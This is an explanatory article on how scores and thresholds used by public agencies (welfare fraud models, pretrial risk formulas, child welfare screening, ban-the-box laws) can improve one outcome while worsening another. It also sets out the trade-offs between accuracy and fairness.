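# Unintended consequences of algorithmic interventions in public systems: why fixing one goal can worsen another

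## How public systems use scores and rules, and how their results are measured

Public agencies use scores, formulas and ranking rules to help decide who receives scarce resources and who bears burdens. Introducing or changing such a rule is an *algorithmic intervention*, and an intervention that improves one outcome can make another worse. This happened in Amsterdam in 2023, when the city piloted a model for selecting welfare applications for investigation. The city had reweighted the training data so that the model would stop wrongly flagging applicants with a migration background more often than others. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a journalistic investigation by Lighthouse Reports based on the city's code and data, found that the model in the pilot was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and that it mostly produced more investigations,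 although the city had wanted fewer.

*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) lists kidney transplants, HIV-prevention counselling, police resources, building inspections, school places and prison sentences among the things that algorithms now help to distribute. Tax agencies also use scores to choose which returns to audit. Selection helps a kidney patient but burdens a taxpayer, so the patient is harmed by being wrongly passed over and the taxpayer by being wrongly selected. An investigation by a child protection agency can both help and hurt, since it may rescue a child but is also an intrusion that few families welcome.

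### From data to outcome

From March 2011 to July 2013, Kentucky assessed pretrial risk with a formula based on twelve yes-or-no questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists in full. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and having no verified means of support added one. The total, between 0 and 24, is the *score*, a number that summarizes what an agency has on record about a case, usually to estimate how likely some outcome is. Kentucky's score estimated the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Each cut-off is a *threshold*, the value at which the treatment of a case changes. The judge saw the risk level but not the score, then set the terms of release.

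Amsterdam's model followed the same steps, but software calculated the weights from past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which explicitly referred to gender or racial background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

Where to set a threshold depends on a judgment about how harmful each kind of mistake is, which the data alone can't settle. For diabetes, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use a threshold of 1.5%, based on medical evidence that the benefits of a screening test typically outweigh its burdens for patients above that level of risk. Where supply is fixed, though, the budget determines the threshold. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agency strictly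 ranks categories of need, serving everyone in the neediest category, then everyone in the next, until the resources run out. The threshold then depends on who else is in the queue, so if ten more families enter the top category, people further down lose their places even though their own circumstances haven't changed.

Risk scores estimate what will happen if nobody steps in, as Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score*. People often read a high score as a recommendation to step in, but the score doesn't estimate whether stepping in would help, which officials also need to know. For example, a defendant who lives far from the courthouse and has no car may have a high risk of missing a hearing, but a free ride may do more for attendance than bail would.

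### Advising, setting a default, deciding

Two agencies can use the same score and get different results, because one may give it more weight in its decisions than the other. A tool that *advises* gives an official information and leaves the response open. One that *sets a default* works through a rule that attaches an expected action to a score, and the official has to choose to depart from it. One that *decides* triggers the action without anyone's judgment. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes much the same spectrum, starting from a system with no algorithm.

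A single tool can play more than one of these roles. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool condenses hundreds of data elements into one score for the workers who take calls and decide whether to *screen in*, or investigate, each report. The score is advice for most calls, but guidelines strongly encourage investigating those with the highest scores, which makes investigation close to a default for them.

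Attaching a default decision to a risk score can change outcomes even when the score stays the same. Kentucky judges already had access to defendants' risk levels in June 2011, when a new law recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Those defendants made up 90% of cases, and in the preceding months judges had released only 32% of them without money bail. The formula did not change, and judges still made the final decision. Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases close to the upper threshold. The proposed explanation is that judges became more lenient because the legislature would now share the blame if a released defendant offended. The results are consistent with this explanation, although court records cannot show what judges were thinking.

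Advice can also have effects that its designer would not expect. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child protection workers, found that workers who could see a risk score shifted their investigations toward children at higher risk of harm on other measures, but did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS that made fraud determinations without human review, as the law professor Rachael Kohl notes. The system wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Some of them lost their homes to foreclosure. The state returned fraud determinations to its staff in August 2015, and in January 2017 the governor signed a law requiring human verification, the Associated Press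 (2017) reported.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a tool's output is a default that officials can change or effectively the decision itself. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews a trial in which judges followed a pretrial tool's recommendations 70% of the time, though they would presumably have reached some of those decisions without it. The European Union's top court treated credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA as decisions in themselves, because a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. In the US, the federal personnel office's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* says an AI output generally does not count as a principal basis for a decision if an official has independently examined the data and the logic before adopting it. But Britain's data regulator, the ICO (2026), points to evidence that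 organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. How often officials depart from a tool's output is therefore better evidence of its role than whether an official formally approves the decision.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 200 of the applications contain errors. The *base rate*, the share of a group that has the property a tool is meant to predict, is 20%. A tool meant to predict errors flags 150 applications, and 90 of those contain errors.

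| | Has errors | Has no errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 110 | 740 | 850 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four error measures come out of these numbers, and they differ in whom they count.

| Measure | Among whom | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | People the tool flags | 60 of 150 | 40% |
| False positive rate | People the tool should not flag | 60 of 800 | 7.5% |
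| False negative rate | People the tool should flag | 110 of 200 | 55% |
| False positive share | Everyone in the group | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |

The same 60 wrong flags look more serious to an investigator, who wastes four visits in ten, than to an applicant with a clean form, whose chance of a wrong flag is 7.5%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these figures, because the tool is right about 830 people in 1,000 and a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 800. Lowering the threshold would usually catch some of the 110 missed cases but also produce more wrong flags. Making two groups equal on one measure can widen the gap between them on another, as happened in Amsterdam.

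An agency can rarely fill in the whole table, because it learns the truth about the 150 people it investigates and usually nothing about the other 850. That is enough to calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share. To calculate the false positive rate and the false negative rate, someone also has to check a sample of the people the tool passed over. Similarly, McKay notes that a judge's mistake on bail comes to light only when a released defendant offends or fails to appear, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up.

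People often quote real figures without their denominators. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of them and found 93% to be wrong. That 93% is a false discovery rate, the share of re-examined fraud findings that were wrong. The share of honest claimants whom the system accused is a different figure, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how many honest claimants there were. Carr's figure of 40,000 people would be only about three-quarters of the flagged cases, but both numbers could be right because the review covered only part of the caseload and one person may account for several cases.

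A *disparity*, a difference between groups in how often something happens to them, needs the same care. Moon and Guha used shelter counts from a large North American city to calculate what would happen if families had priority over single adults for permanent housing and there were homes for only 5% of the shelter population. Refugees would have a 5.5% chance of a home and non-refugees a 4.4% chance. A policymaker may see a gap of about one percentage point, while a non-refugee in the shelter may see that refugees have a 26% better chance (25% on the rounded rates). The rule doesn't use refugee status, but the gap arises because a larger share of refugees than of other residents are in families.

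Differences and ratios can also change differently over time. If a small budget increase raises one group's chance from 40% to 41% and another's from 1% to 2%, the difference stays at 39 percentage points while the ratio falls by about half.

### Goals, metrics and baselines

These measures are all substitutes for an agency's actual goal. A child protection agency wants children to be safe, but nobody can observe future maltreatment directly. Developers therefore train models on a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for something they cannot measure. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) gives two examples, a repeat referral and a placement in foster care within the next two years. Both depend on what callers and officials do as well as on what happens to the child. A model can predict placements accurately and still reproduce the flaws in earlier placement decisions.

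A better measurement can reveal the damage from a poor proxy. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a patient with diabetes, then compared its scores with a record that also counted blood tests from everyone in the survey. The scores underestimated risk in every group, but the underestimates were largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because these patients have less access to doctors. The metric an agency uses to judge its own success can also diverge from its goal. The number of children in foster care may fall because families have become safer, or because the agency has stopped looking for children at risk.

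A claim that something got worse also needs a *baseline*, the earlier practice used for comparison. Amsterdam's 22% gap between women and men disappointed the city, but it was not clearly worse than what came before, because the city's earlier tests had found that its caseworkers also wrongly investigated women more often than men. The pilot could not show whether the gap had grown, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely and left nothing to compare it with.

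In Kentucky, the size of the result depends on the baseline. After the law, lenient decisions rose by 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants and by around 40% among those near the upper threshold. However, the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which Albright estimates they had done in only about 80% of cases before. Part of the rise therefore reflects judges who had begun to look at the prediction. Adjusting for this, the estimated increase from the recommendation alone is between 30 and 40% near the threshold.

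### Side effects, foreseen and unforeseen

In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences. Most later writers call them "unintended", which blurs the difference between side effects that nobody foresaw and those that people foresaw and accepted. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects accepts them without intending them. Policymakers often do the same. A better forecast would have changed nothing in those cases, so the question is whether the benefits justified the side effects.

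Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court, where Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. If the city tries to maximize appearances, it gains 730 and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. If it requires an even split, it gains 710. An official might decide that an even split justifies 20 more missed hearings, but one who imposes it without comparing the totals causes them unintentionally.

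Those numbers come from a *simulation*, a computer model used to forecast the effects of a proposed rule. The analyst specifies who enters the system, what can happen to them at each step and how likely each event is, then runs the model with and without the rule and compares the results. The people in it may be imaginary, as in the voucher example, or the model may draw on real records. *A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System* (Du, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) took the number of children entering care and the length of their stays from federal data. Because those data cover only children already in care, the researchers had to assume what share of reports the agency screened in. They varied part of that assumption to see how much it affected their results.

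## Why improving one outcome can worsen another

In a 1936 essay, Merton tried to explain why purposeful action so often has results that nobody planned. He wrote that people lack information, assume that what worked before will work again, or sometimes want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider anything else. He also noticed that a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes and so turn out false. His account helps explain why people fail to foresee side effects. Economists and planners later did more to explain why side effects arise. They can come from scarce capacity, having fewer policy tools than goals, rewarding only what is easy to measure, the way people respond to a new rule, and effects that build up over time.

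### Scarce capacity

Suppose a child protection agency can make 100 home visits a month and serves two groups of families, A and B. Among families who only just make or miss the list for a visit, a visit prevents harm with probability 0.30 in group A and 0.20 in group B. If the agency moves 20 of these visits from A to B, it prevents about four more harms in B (20 × 0.20) and about six fewer in A (20 × 0.30). Group B gets more help, but about two more harms occur overall.

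Each way of splitting the agency's visits prevents some number of harms and gives group B some share of the visits. The *trade-off frontier* is the set of policies from which the agency cannot improve one goal without worsening the other. The *shadow price* of a constraint is how much of the main goal the agency gives up when it tightens the constraint by one unit. The agency maximizes H_A(a) + H_B(b), the harms prevented by *a* visits to group A and *b* visits to group B, where *a* + *b* = 100 and *b* must be at least some minimum. While that minimum binds, raising it by one visit prevents 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 fewer harms, the difference between the two marginal probabilities. An extra visit to group A prevents 0.30 harms, so adding about seven visits to the agency's capacity would offset the two additional harms.

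The shadow price usually starts near zero and rises. An agency that cared only about the total would move visits to the group with the higher marginal probability until the two groups' probabilities were equal. Moving one more visit for the sake of equity would then barely lower the total. Each further move would lower it more, because the agency would be passing over higher-risk families in one group to reach lower-risk families in the other.

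In the imaginary programme of rides to court that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used, each successive increase in Black residents' share of the rides reduces court appearances by a larger amount. Raising the share from 30% to 50% results in 20 fewer appearances, going from 50% to 70% results in another 90 fewer, and going from 70% to 90% results in another 100 fewer. The researchers also asked 144 Americans which split they preferred. Only 19% chose the one with the most appearances, and an even split was the most popular.

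The best-known illustration of such a trade-off comes from the American economist Arthur Okun's *Equality and Efficiency: The Big Tradeoff* (1975). Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is lost on the way, and people can reasonably disagree about how much loss to accept.

An agency that starts inside the frontier doesn't face this choice yet. Suppose an outdated rule sends 30 of the 100 visits to families for whom a visit prevents harm with a probability of only 0.05. If the agency gives 15 of those visits to group A and 15 to group B, at the marginal rates above, both groups gain and the agency prevents six more harms. Real agencies can have this kind of slack. San Jose, California, sorted apartment buildings into tiers for safety inspections and revised the tiers every three to six years. *Empirical observation of negligible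 fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports that, on past data, a predictive model increased the share of inspections that found a serious violation by 30% relative to the tiers. A city in that position could use part of the gain to improve equity and still find more violations than before.

### More targets than levers

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described a different obstacle in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). A government that wants to hit several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent instruments. A benefits agency with one threshold has one instrument, so if it sets the threshold to send investigators 150 cases, it can't also choose the gap in false negative rates between two groups of applicants. Setting a separate threshold for each group gives the agency a second instrument.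 Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani explain that only one combination of thresholds then fills the available places and equalizes the false negative rates.

The law may rule that out. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that US courts automatically apply closer scrutiny to government decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender. An agency that must use a single threshold has to look for its second instrument elsewhere, for example in what happens to people after it selects them.

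Even separate thresholds can't equalize everything. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the common error measures depend on one another through the base rate:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)] × (1 − false negative rate)

The benefits tool in the previous section had a false positive rate of 7.5% in a group with a base rate of 20%. Suppose it has the same false discovery rate (40%) and false negative rate (55%) in another group, where only 10% of applications contain errors. It would flag 75 of every 1,000 applications in that group, 30 of them wrongly, for a false positive rate of 3.3%. As long as the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, an agency that equalizes two of these rates across the groups will leave the third unequal.

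### Measured and unmeasured work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks in a 1991 paper on incentives. If an employer can measure only one task and pays for it, workers shift effort to it from the others. For example, a caseworker might spend 20 hours a week on home visits and 20 on following up with families. If the agency starts paying a bonus for each visit, the caseworker might spend 30 hours on visits and 10 on follow-up. Recorded visits would rise by half and follow-up would fall by half, but only the rise would appear in the agency's statistics. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can work better than a bonus when an important part of the job is hard to measure.

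The British economist Charles Goodhart had similarly argued in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote a year later that the more weight an indicator carries in public decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it. Campbell's point covers cheating, but the caseworker in the example has done nothing dishonest.

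A model trained on a proxy can have the same problem without anyone changing their behaviour. In Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the law professor Julian Nyarko gives an example from criminal justice. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data record only whether the police arrest that person again. Adding a defendant's ZIP code makes predictions of rearrest more accurate but predictions of reoffending less accurate, because some neighbourhoods have more police than others. A developer who checked the model only against arrest records would see an improvement.

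### Responses to the rule

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized the models that governments used to forecast the effects of economic policy. The models relied on patterns in how people had behaved under old policies, and those patterns could change under a new one. Suppose 500 tax returns a year claim slightly more than $10,000 for some deduction, and 200 of those claims are false. Based on past data, auditing every claim above $10,000 should catch all 200. If 150 of the cheats hear about the rule and claim $9,900 instead, the audits catch only 50, and 300 of the 350 people audited are honest.

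A rule that hides information can also lead people to look for a substitute. "Ban the box" laws, which involve no algorithm, are a well-studied example. They remove the box asking about a criminal record from job applications and make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask, often until they have made a conditional offer. By 2021, 37 states and 150 cities and counties had some version of the policy. Supporters hoped it would help people with records find work and, because Black men are more likely to have a record, also narrow the racial gap in employment.

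The worry was that employers who could no longer see a criminal record would guess who had one. Economists use the term *statistical discrimination* for judging an individual by the average of a group. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, cite a precedent from drug testing that is consistent with this worry. Black employment rose after employers began testing workers for drugs, most of all among low-skilled men, although many people had expected the tests to hurt Black applicants. The tests let men who did not use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have relied on race.

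For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box policies took effect there in 2015. The jobs were entry-level and low-paid, mostly at restaurant and retail chains. Each employer received a pair of applications, one with a distinctly Black name and one with a distinctly white name, and the researchers randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction. When the application form asked about criminal records, applicants without a conviction received 63% more callbacks than applicants with one, so the laws were addressing a real obstacle.

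J-PAL, a poverty research network, summarizes the experiment in *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, which gives the callback rates at companies that removed the box.

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 points |
| After | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 points |

In relative terms, white applicants' advantage grew from 7% to 43%. Most of the change in callback rates came from white applicants' gains. The rate for Black applicants fell slightly overall, as those with a conviction did somewhat better than before and those without one did substantially worse. Employers also appear to have guessed badly about who had a criminal record. Having a high-school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma predicts a record much better than race does, yet it made no difference to the fictitious applicants' callbacks.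 Agan and Starr conclude that employers were relying on an exaggerated idea of racial differences in conviction rates.

The experiment used fictitious applicants, who couldn't be hired, so it could not measure the policy's effect on employment. Doleac and Hansen looked for that effect in data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey. Places adopted the policy at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in employment in places with and without it. They concentrated on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to include people who had recently left prison. Among Black men in this group, the probability of having a job fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. Among Hispanic men it fell by 2.3 points, though the evidence was weaker. The losses were larger when unemployment was high and employers could be more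 selective, and older Black men without a degree became more likely to have a job. Both patterns are consistent with employers avoiding the groups they thought most likely to have a recent conviction.

Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, cast doubt on these losses. Using the same survey, they found almost the same fall in young Black men's employment up to 2014, but when they extended the data to 2019, the estimate shrank to 2.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. The earlier fall came mainly from laws that applied only to state government jobs. Those laws appeared to reduce young Black men's employment by 10 points, which is hard to believe when so few of these men work for a state. Kaestner and Wang therefore think the earlier result was probably spurious. However, their own estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one Doleac and Hansen reported.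 Its standard error implies a 95% range from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of about half a point.

Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of laws Doleac and Hansen had used. The results from the Current Population Survey hardly changed. But the much larger American Community Survey showed no significant effect, and the difference between the two surveys' results was too large to be due to chance. Burton and Wasser could not fully explain it.

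It is also unclear whether the laws help people with records. Of the seven employment studies that Kaestner and Wang count, including their own, two found a benefit, three found no effect and two found harm. One of the favourable studies found that people with convictions became about four percentage points more likely to hold a public-sector job. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examined hiring records from a Texas medical university that adopted the policy voluntarily in 2014. Applicants with records were about as likely to receive a conditional offer after adoption as before. The study covered a single employer, had no comparison group and lacked data on race.

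The experiment is strong evidence that employers treated race as a substitute for the missing information. The evidence that this reduced employment among young Black men is much weaker, partly because many employers may never have stopped asking about criminal records. In 2016, about a fifth of businesses in the Minneapolis area still asked about them on application forms, in breach of the law. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law withdrew its guidance on limiting background checks in October 2026, although state and local laws still apply.

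### Effects that build up

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in 1973 that problems of social policy are "wicked", partly because a policy's consequences keep spreading, with no natural point to stop counting them, and because every attempt at a solution changes the situation for the next one. Planners cannot build a motorway as an experiment and cheaply remove it if it disappoints. Small changes can also accumulate, such as when slightly more people enter a system each month than leave it. This matters in the foster care simulation in the next section.

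A decision's effects can also change the data used for the next decision. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, model a lender that approves everyone whose chance of repaying on time is above some threshold. Borrowers who pay on time become more creditworthy, and those who pay late become less so. If a timely payment raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan by 5 percentage points and a late one lowers it by 10, a borrower with a 90% chance gains 3.5 points on average (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10). One with a 70% chance gains 0.5 points, and one with a 50% chance loses 2.5. Borrowers with less than a two-thirds chance become less creditworthy on average.

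If the lender sets its threshold at two-thirds, borrowers at every level above it gain on average, but those who started out ahead gain more, so the gap between a richer and a poorer group widens. Lowering the threshold gives loans to people they will hurt on average, while raising it denies loans to people they would help. Zhang and Hosoi prove that, under certain conditions, every threshold either maintains the inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the worse-off one, so the lender cannot achieve both growth and equality by changing the threshold alone.

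A change outside the algorithm can do more. If the penalty for a late payment falls from 10 points to 5, the borrower with a 90% chance gains 4 points and the one with a 70% chance gains 2, so the difference between their gains shrinks from 3 points to 2. These results depend on the model's assumption that a refusal leaves an applicant's prospects unchanged. If being refused a mortgage makes a family poorer, a lower threshold would look better than it does here.

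### The case against fairness constraints

A rule may require a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group, which can mean lending to people who are likely to default. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) discusses how these defaults could lower the average credit score of the group the rule was supposed to help. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue more broadly that two common requirements can harm the people they are meant to protect, even when decisions don't affect people's later scores. One is that a model must ignore characteristics such as race and gender. The other is that some measure, such as the selection rate or the false negative rate, must be equal across groups.

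Suppose that a decision affects only the person it is about, that its benefits exceed its burdens above a certain level of risk, and that the agency can estimate risk accurately. The best policy for every individual is to act if their risk is above that level, whatever group they belong to. If two groups differ in their distribution of risk, an agency following this policy will have different selection and error rates for each group. To remove those differences, it has to use a different threshold for each group, which means acting on some people in one group who would be better left alone and leaving out some in the other who would have benefited. Group averages such as these rates depend on everyone in the group, including people far from the threshold, so they can't show whether the agency treats people at the threshold alike. Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

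In their diabetes screening example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues set the threshold at a risk of 1.5%. With accurate estimates, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients are above that level. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Equalizing the false negative rates leads to almost the same thresholds. Either way, some white patients would have tests that do them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss tests they need. A model that ignores race has similar effects, because it underestimates Asian patients' risk and overestimates white patients' risk. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test, and about 9% of white patients would have an unnecessary one.

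Both groups can lose, but the loss may be small. The benefits and burdens of a test are equal at the threshold by definition, so a patient whose risk is close to it, such as 1.4% or 1.6%, loses little from the wrong decision. Some people may also have reasons to accept the loss. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that a model that uses race might encourage false beliefs about innate differences between races, and that some people might object to it on principle, whatever its effects on health.

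Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold isn't always best, particularly when a decision affects other people. For example, a diverse student body may benefit every student, and different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. They also don't think accurate-looking scores are enough. A bank could judge applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. Its scores might match each area's average default rate, but it would still turn away creditworthy people in poor neighbourhoods.

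### When fairness costs little

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani measured the trade-off involved in equalizing in four programmes with too few resources to meet the need. One could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas. The others were San Jose's housing inspections, support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador, and help for 1,000 classroom fundraising appeals in the US. The last was a hypothetical programme that the researchers built from public data.

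For each programme, the researchers trained models on past records and picked the cases with the highest scores. They judged accuracy by *precision*, the share of selected cases that turned out to have the predicted outcome, and fairness by *recall*, the share of people in need whom the programme would reach. All the unadjusted models had large disparities in recall. In Johnson County, it was at least 40% higher for white residents than for Black residents. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group to equalize recall and tested the thresholds on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point.

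Some of the same researchers found a modest trade-off in other work. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which wanted to prepare social service plans for 150 people likely to face new misdemeanour charges. Hispanic people were underrepresented among the 150 highest scores. Equalizing recall reduced precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, so three fewer of the 150 plans would be used.

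These results are compatible with the argument about diabetes, because the two concern different situations. Anyone in the US could have a diabetes test if doctors thought it worthwhile, so refusing one to an Asian patient doesn't free up a test for somebody who needs it more. When places are scarce, someone in need will miss out under any rule. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suggest that scarcity also limits the loss from reallocating places. A small programme selects only from the top of the list, where people in need are common both just above and just below the threshold, so the person who gains a place is almost as likely to need it as the person who loses one. In the home-visit example, the marginal probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.29, and after moving 20 visits the programme would miss only 0.2 more harms.

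The same reasoning implies that making selection fairer could reduce precision more in a larger programme, which selects people further down the list. In Johnson County, precision held up at every programme size the researchers tried, but they don't claim that this is true everywhere. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) found that, on a standard dataset, measured fairness varied widely with the share of people selected, so a result at one level of capacity may not hold at another. Precision could also fall more if the data predict need much less well for one group than for another, since the thresholds would then have to move further apart. The four-programme study covered only programmes that offer help, so it did not test tools that select people for punishment, where false positives matter most.

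Some people can lose even when the average stays stable. Equalizing recall in a programme of fixed size moves places from people with higher scores to people with lower ones, which some critics consider unfair in itself. The Los Angeles researchers reply that an agency does the same thing, less visibly, whenever it chooses a fairer model over a more accurate one.

An agency can use its own records to estimate the tradeoff before it decides. In Los Angeles, the researchers calculated that the office would need to prepare 218 plans to equalize recall while keeping all 150 of the highest-scoring people, and 228 to reach each group in proportion to its rate of new cases. City officials could then compare the cost of about 70 more plans with the loss of three useful ones.

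## A simulated screening model in New York's foster care system

Du and colleagues simulated what would have happened in 2018 if New York State had let an algorithm choose which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. New York had not adopted such a tool, and the researchers based theirs on one from Allegheny County, where a score advises hotline staff. In the simulation, the algorithm made every screening decision. However they set it up, the number of children in foster care rose. The gap between the numbers of Black and white children in care also widened. Most of the increase in foster care came from children who would stay for a long time. The size of the increase depends largely on an assumption about how many of those children's cases staff already investigate.

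### The two goals

Racial equity is a stated goal of New York's child welfare system. In 2024, Black children made up 14.5% of the state's children but 34.7% of those in foster care, according to *New York*, a data profile from the Administration for Children and Families. White children made up 45.8% of the state's children and 22.7% of those in care.

The goal of having fewer children in care comes from the Family First Prevention Services Act, a federal law enacted in February 2018. The Act changes what federal money pays for, but doesn't cap the number of children in care. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Family First Prevention Services Act* (2018) describes new optional funding for mental health care, treatment for substance use and parenting programmes. The State of Indiana's *Family First Prevention Services Act summary* (2019) explains that this money can support children at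 imminent risk of entering foster care, and their parents, for up to 12 months. The Act also stops most federal payments for group care after two weeks, with exceptions such as accredited treatment programmes.

A state that wants to spend prevention money well has a reason to predict which children are at risk. The writer J. Khadijah Abdurahman argued in 2021 that the Act is based on the assumption that better data will lead to predictive tools that help solve the system's problems. Du and colleagues asked whether one such tool would serve both goals.

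### From a report to discharge

After hotline staff screen in a report, a caseworker reviews the family's records, usually visits the home, and *substantiates* the report if evidence supports the concern. A judge then typically decides whether to remove the child. Once a child is in foster care, judges and caseworkers keep reviewing the case until the child can go home or move to a permanent alternative such as adoption or guardianship.

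The researchers had good data for the later part of this process from AFCARS, a federal database that records the age, race and placement of every child in foster care. They used New York's records from 2000 to 2017 for children listed as Black or white. They counted how many children of each race and age entered care each month, then projected entries for the following months from the typical month-to-month change, which was close to zero. For example, the number of Black one-year-olds entering care grew by an average of 0.25 a month.

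The researchers then looked at how long children stayed in care. For every combination of age and race, the lengths of stay fell into two groups, short and long. Short stays accounted for 10 to 30% of entries and usually lasted less than a month. The researchers, some of whom have worked in child welfare, associate short stays with events such as a parent's brief time in jail, and long stays with problems such as poverty. A court won't usually remove a child because the family is homeless, but it often requires the parents to have housing before the child can return. The researchers used the same records to estimate the probability that a child would still be in care after any given number of months.

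For the steps before a child enters care, which AFCARS does not cover, the researchers assumed the following rates.

| | Staff screen in | Investigators substantiate | Enter care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-stay cases | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Short-stay cases | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The simulation also tested lower screening rates, 8% and 6%, for short-stay cases involving Black children. It has no separate step for removal, so every child with a substantiated report enters care.

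The researchers used these rates to work backwards from entries to reports. For 490 long-stay children to enter care, staff must have investigated 700 of 1,000 reported children. For 120 short-stay children to enter, staff must have investigated 1,200 of 12,000. Nobody can check these rates directly, because a child who never entered care has no length of stay.

### Stocks and flows

The number of children in care at a given moment is a *stock*, and the entries and exits that change it are *flows*. New York began the 2024 federal fiscal year with 14,592 children in care. During the year 6,677 entered and 6,517 left, so 14,752 were in care at the end.

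When children enter care at a steady rate, the number in care equals the number of entries per day multiplied by the average length of stay in days. Among white children who entered care at age 10, the median long stay was 680 days and the median short stay was 10. If 100 such children entered each year for long stays, about 186 would be in care on a typical day (100 × 680 ÷ 365), compared with about three if they entered for short stays. One long-stay entry therefore adds as much to the number in care as 68 short ones. These figures are approximate because they use medians instead of averages.

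A rule can therefore reduce the number of children who enter care each year and still increase the number in care at any one time. It can also take years to have its full effect, because children who enter for long stays accumulate until the earliest begin to leave.

Differences in length of stay alone can also create racial gaps. For Black children who entered at age 10, the median long stay was 804 days. If equal numbers of Black and white children entered for long stays, about 18% more Black children than white children would eventually be in care.

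### The forecast for 2018

Before adding the algorithm, Du and colleagues checked whether the simulation could reproduce New York's real foster care numbers. Using only data up to 2017, they forecast the number of Black and white children in care for each month from November 2017 to September 2018. For both groups, the correlation between the forecast and the real count was 0.98, where 1 means the two rose and fell exactly in step. For the Black share of children in care, the correlation was 0.78.

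A high correlation doesn't by itself mean that a forecast is accurate, because a forecast that was 1,000 children too high every month would have a correlation of 1. The researchers' graph does show the forecast close to the real counts, but foster care numbers are fairly easy to forecast over a few months because most of the children who will be in care are already there. The 2024 figures imply that even over a full year, at least 55% of the children in care at the end had been there at the start.

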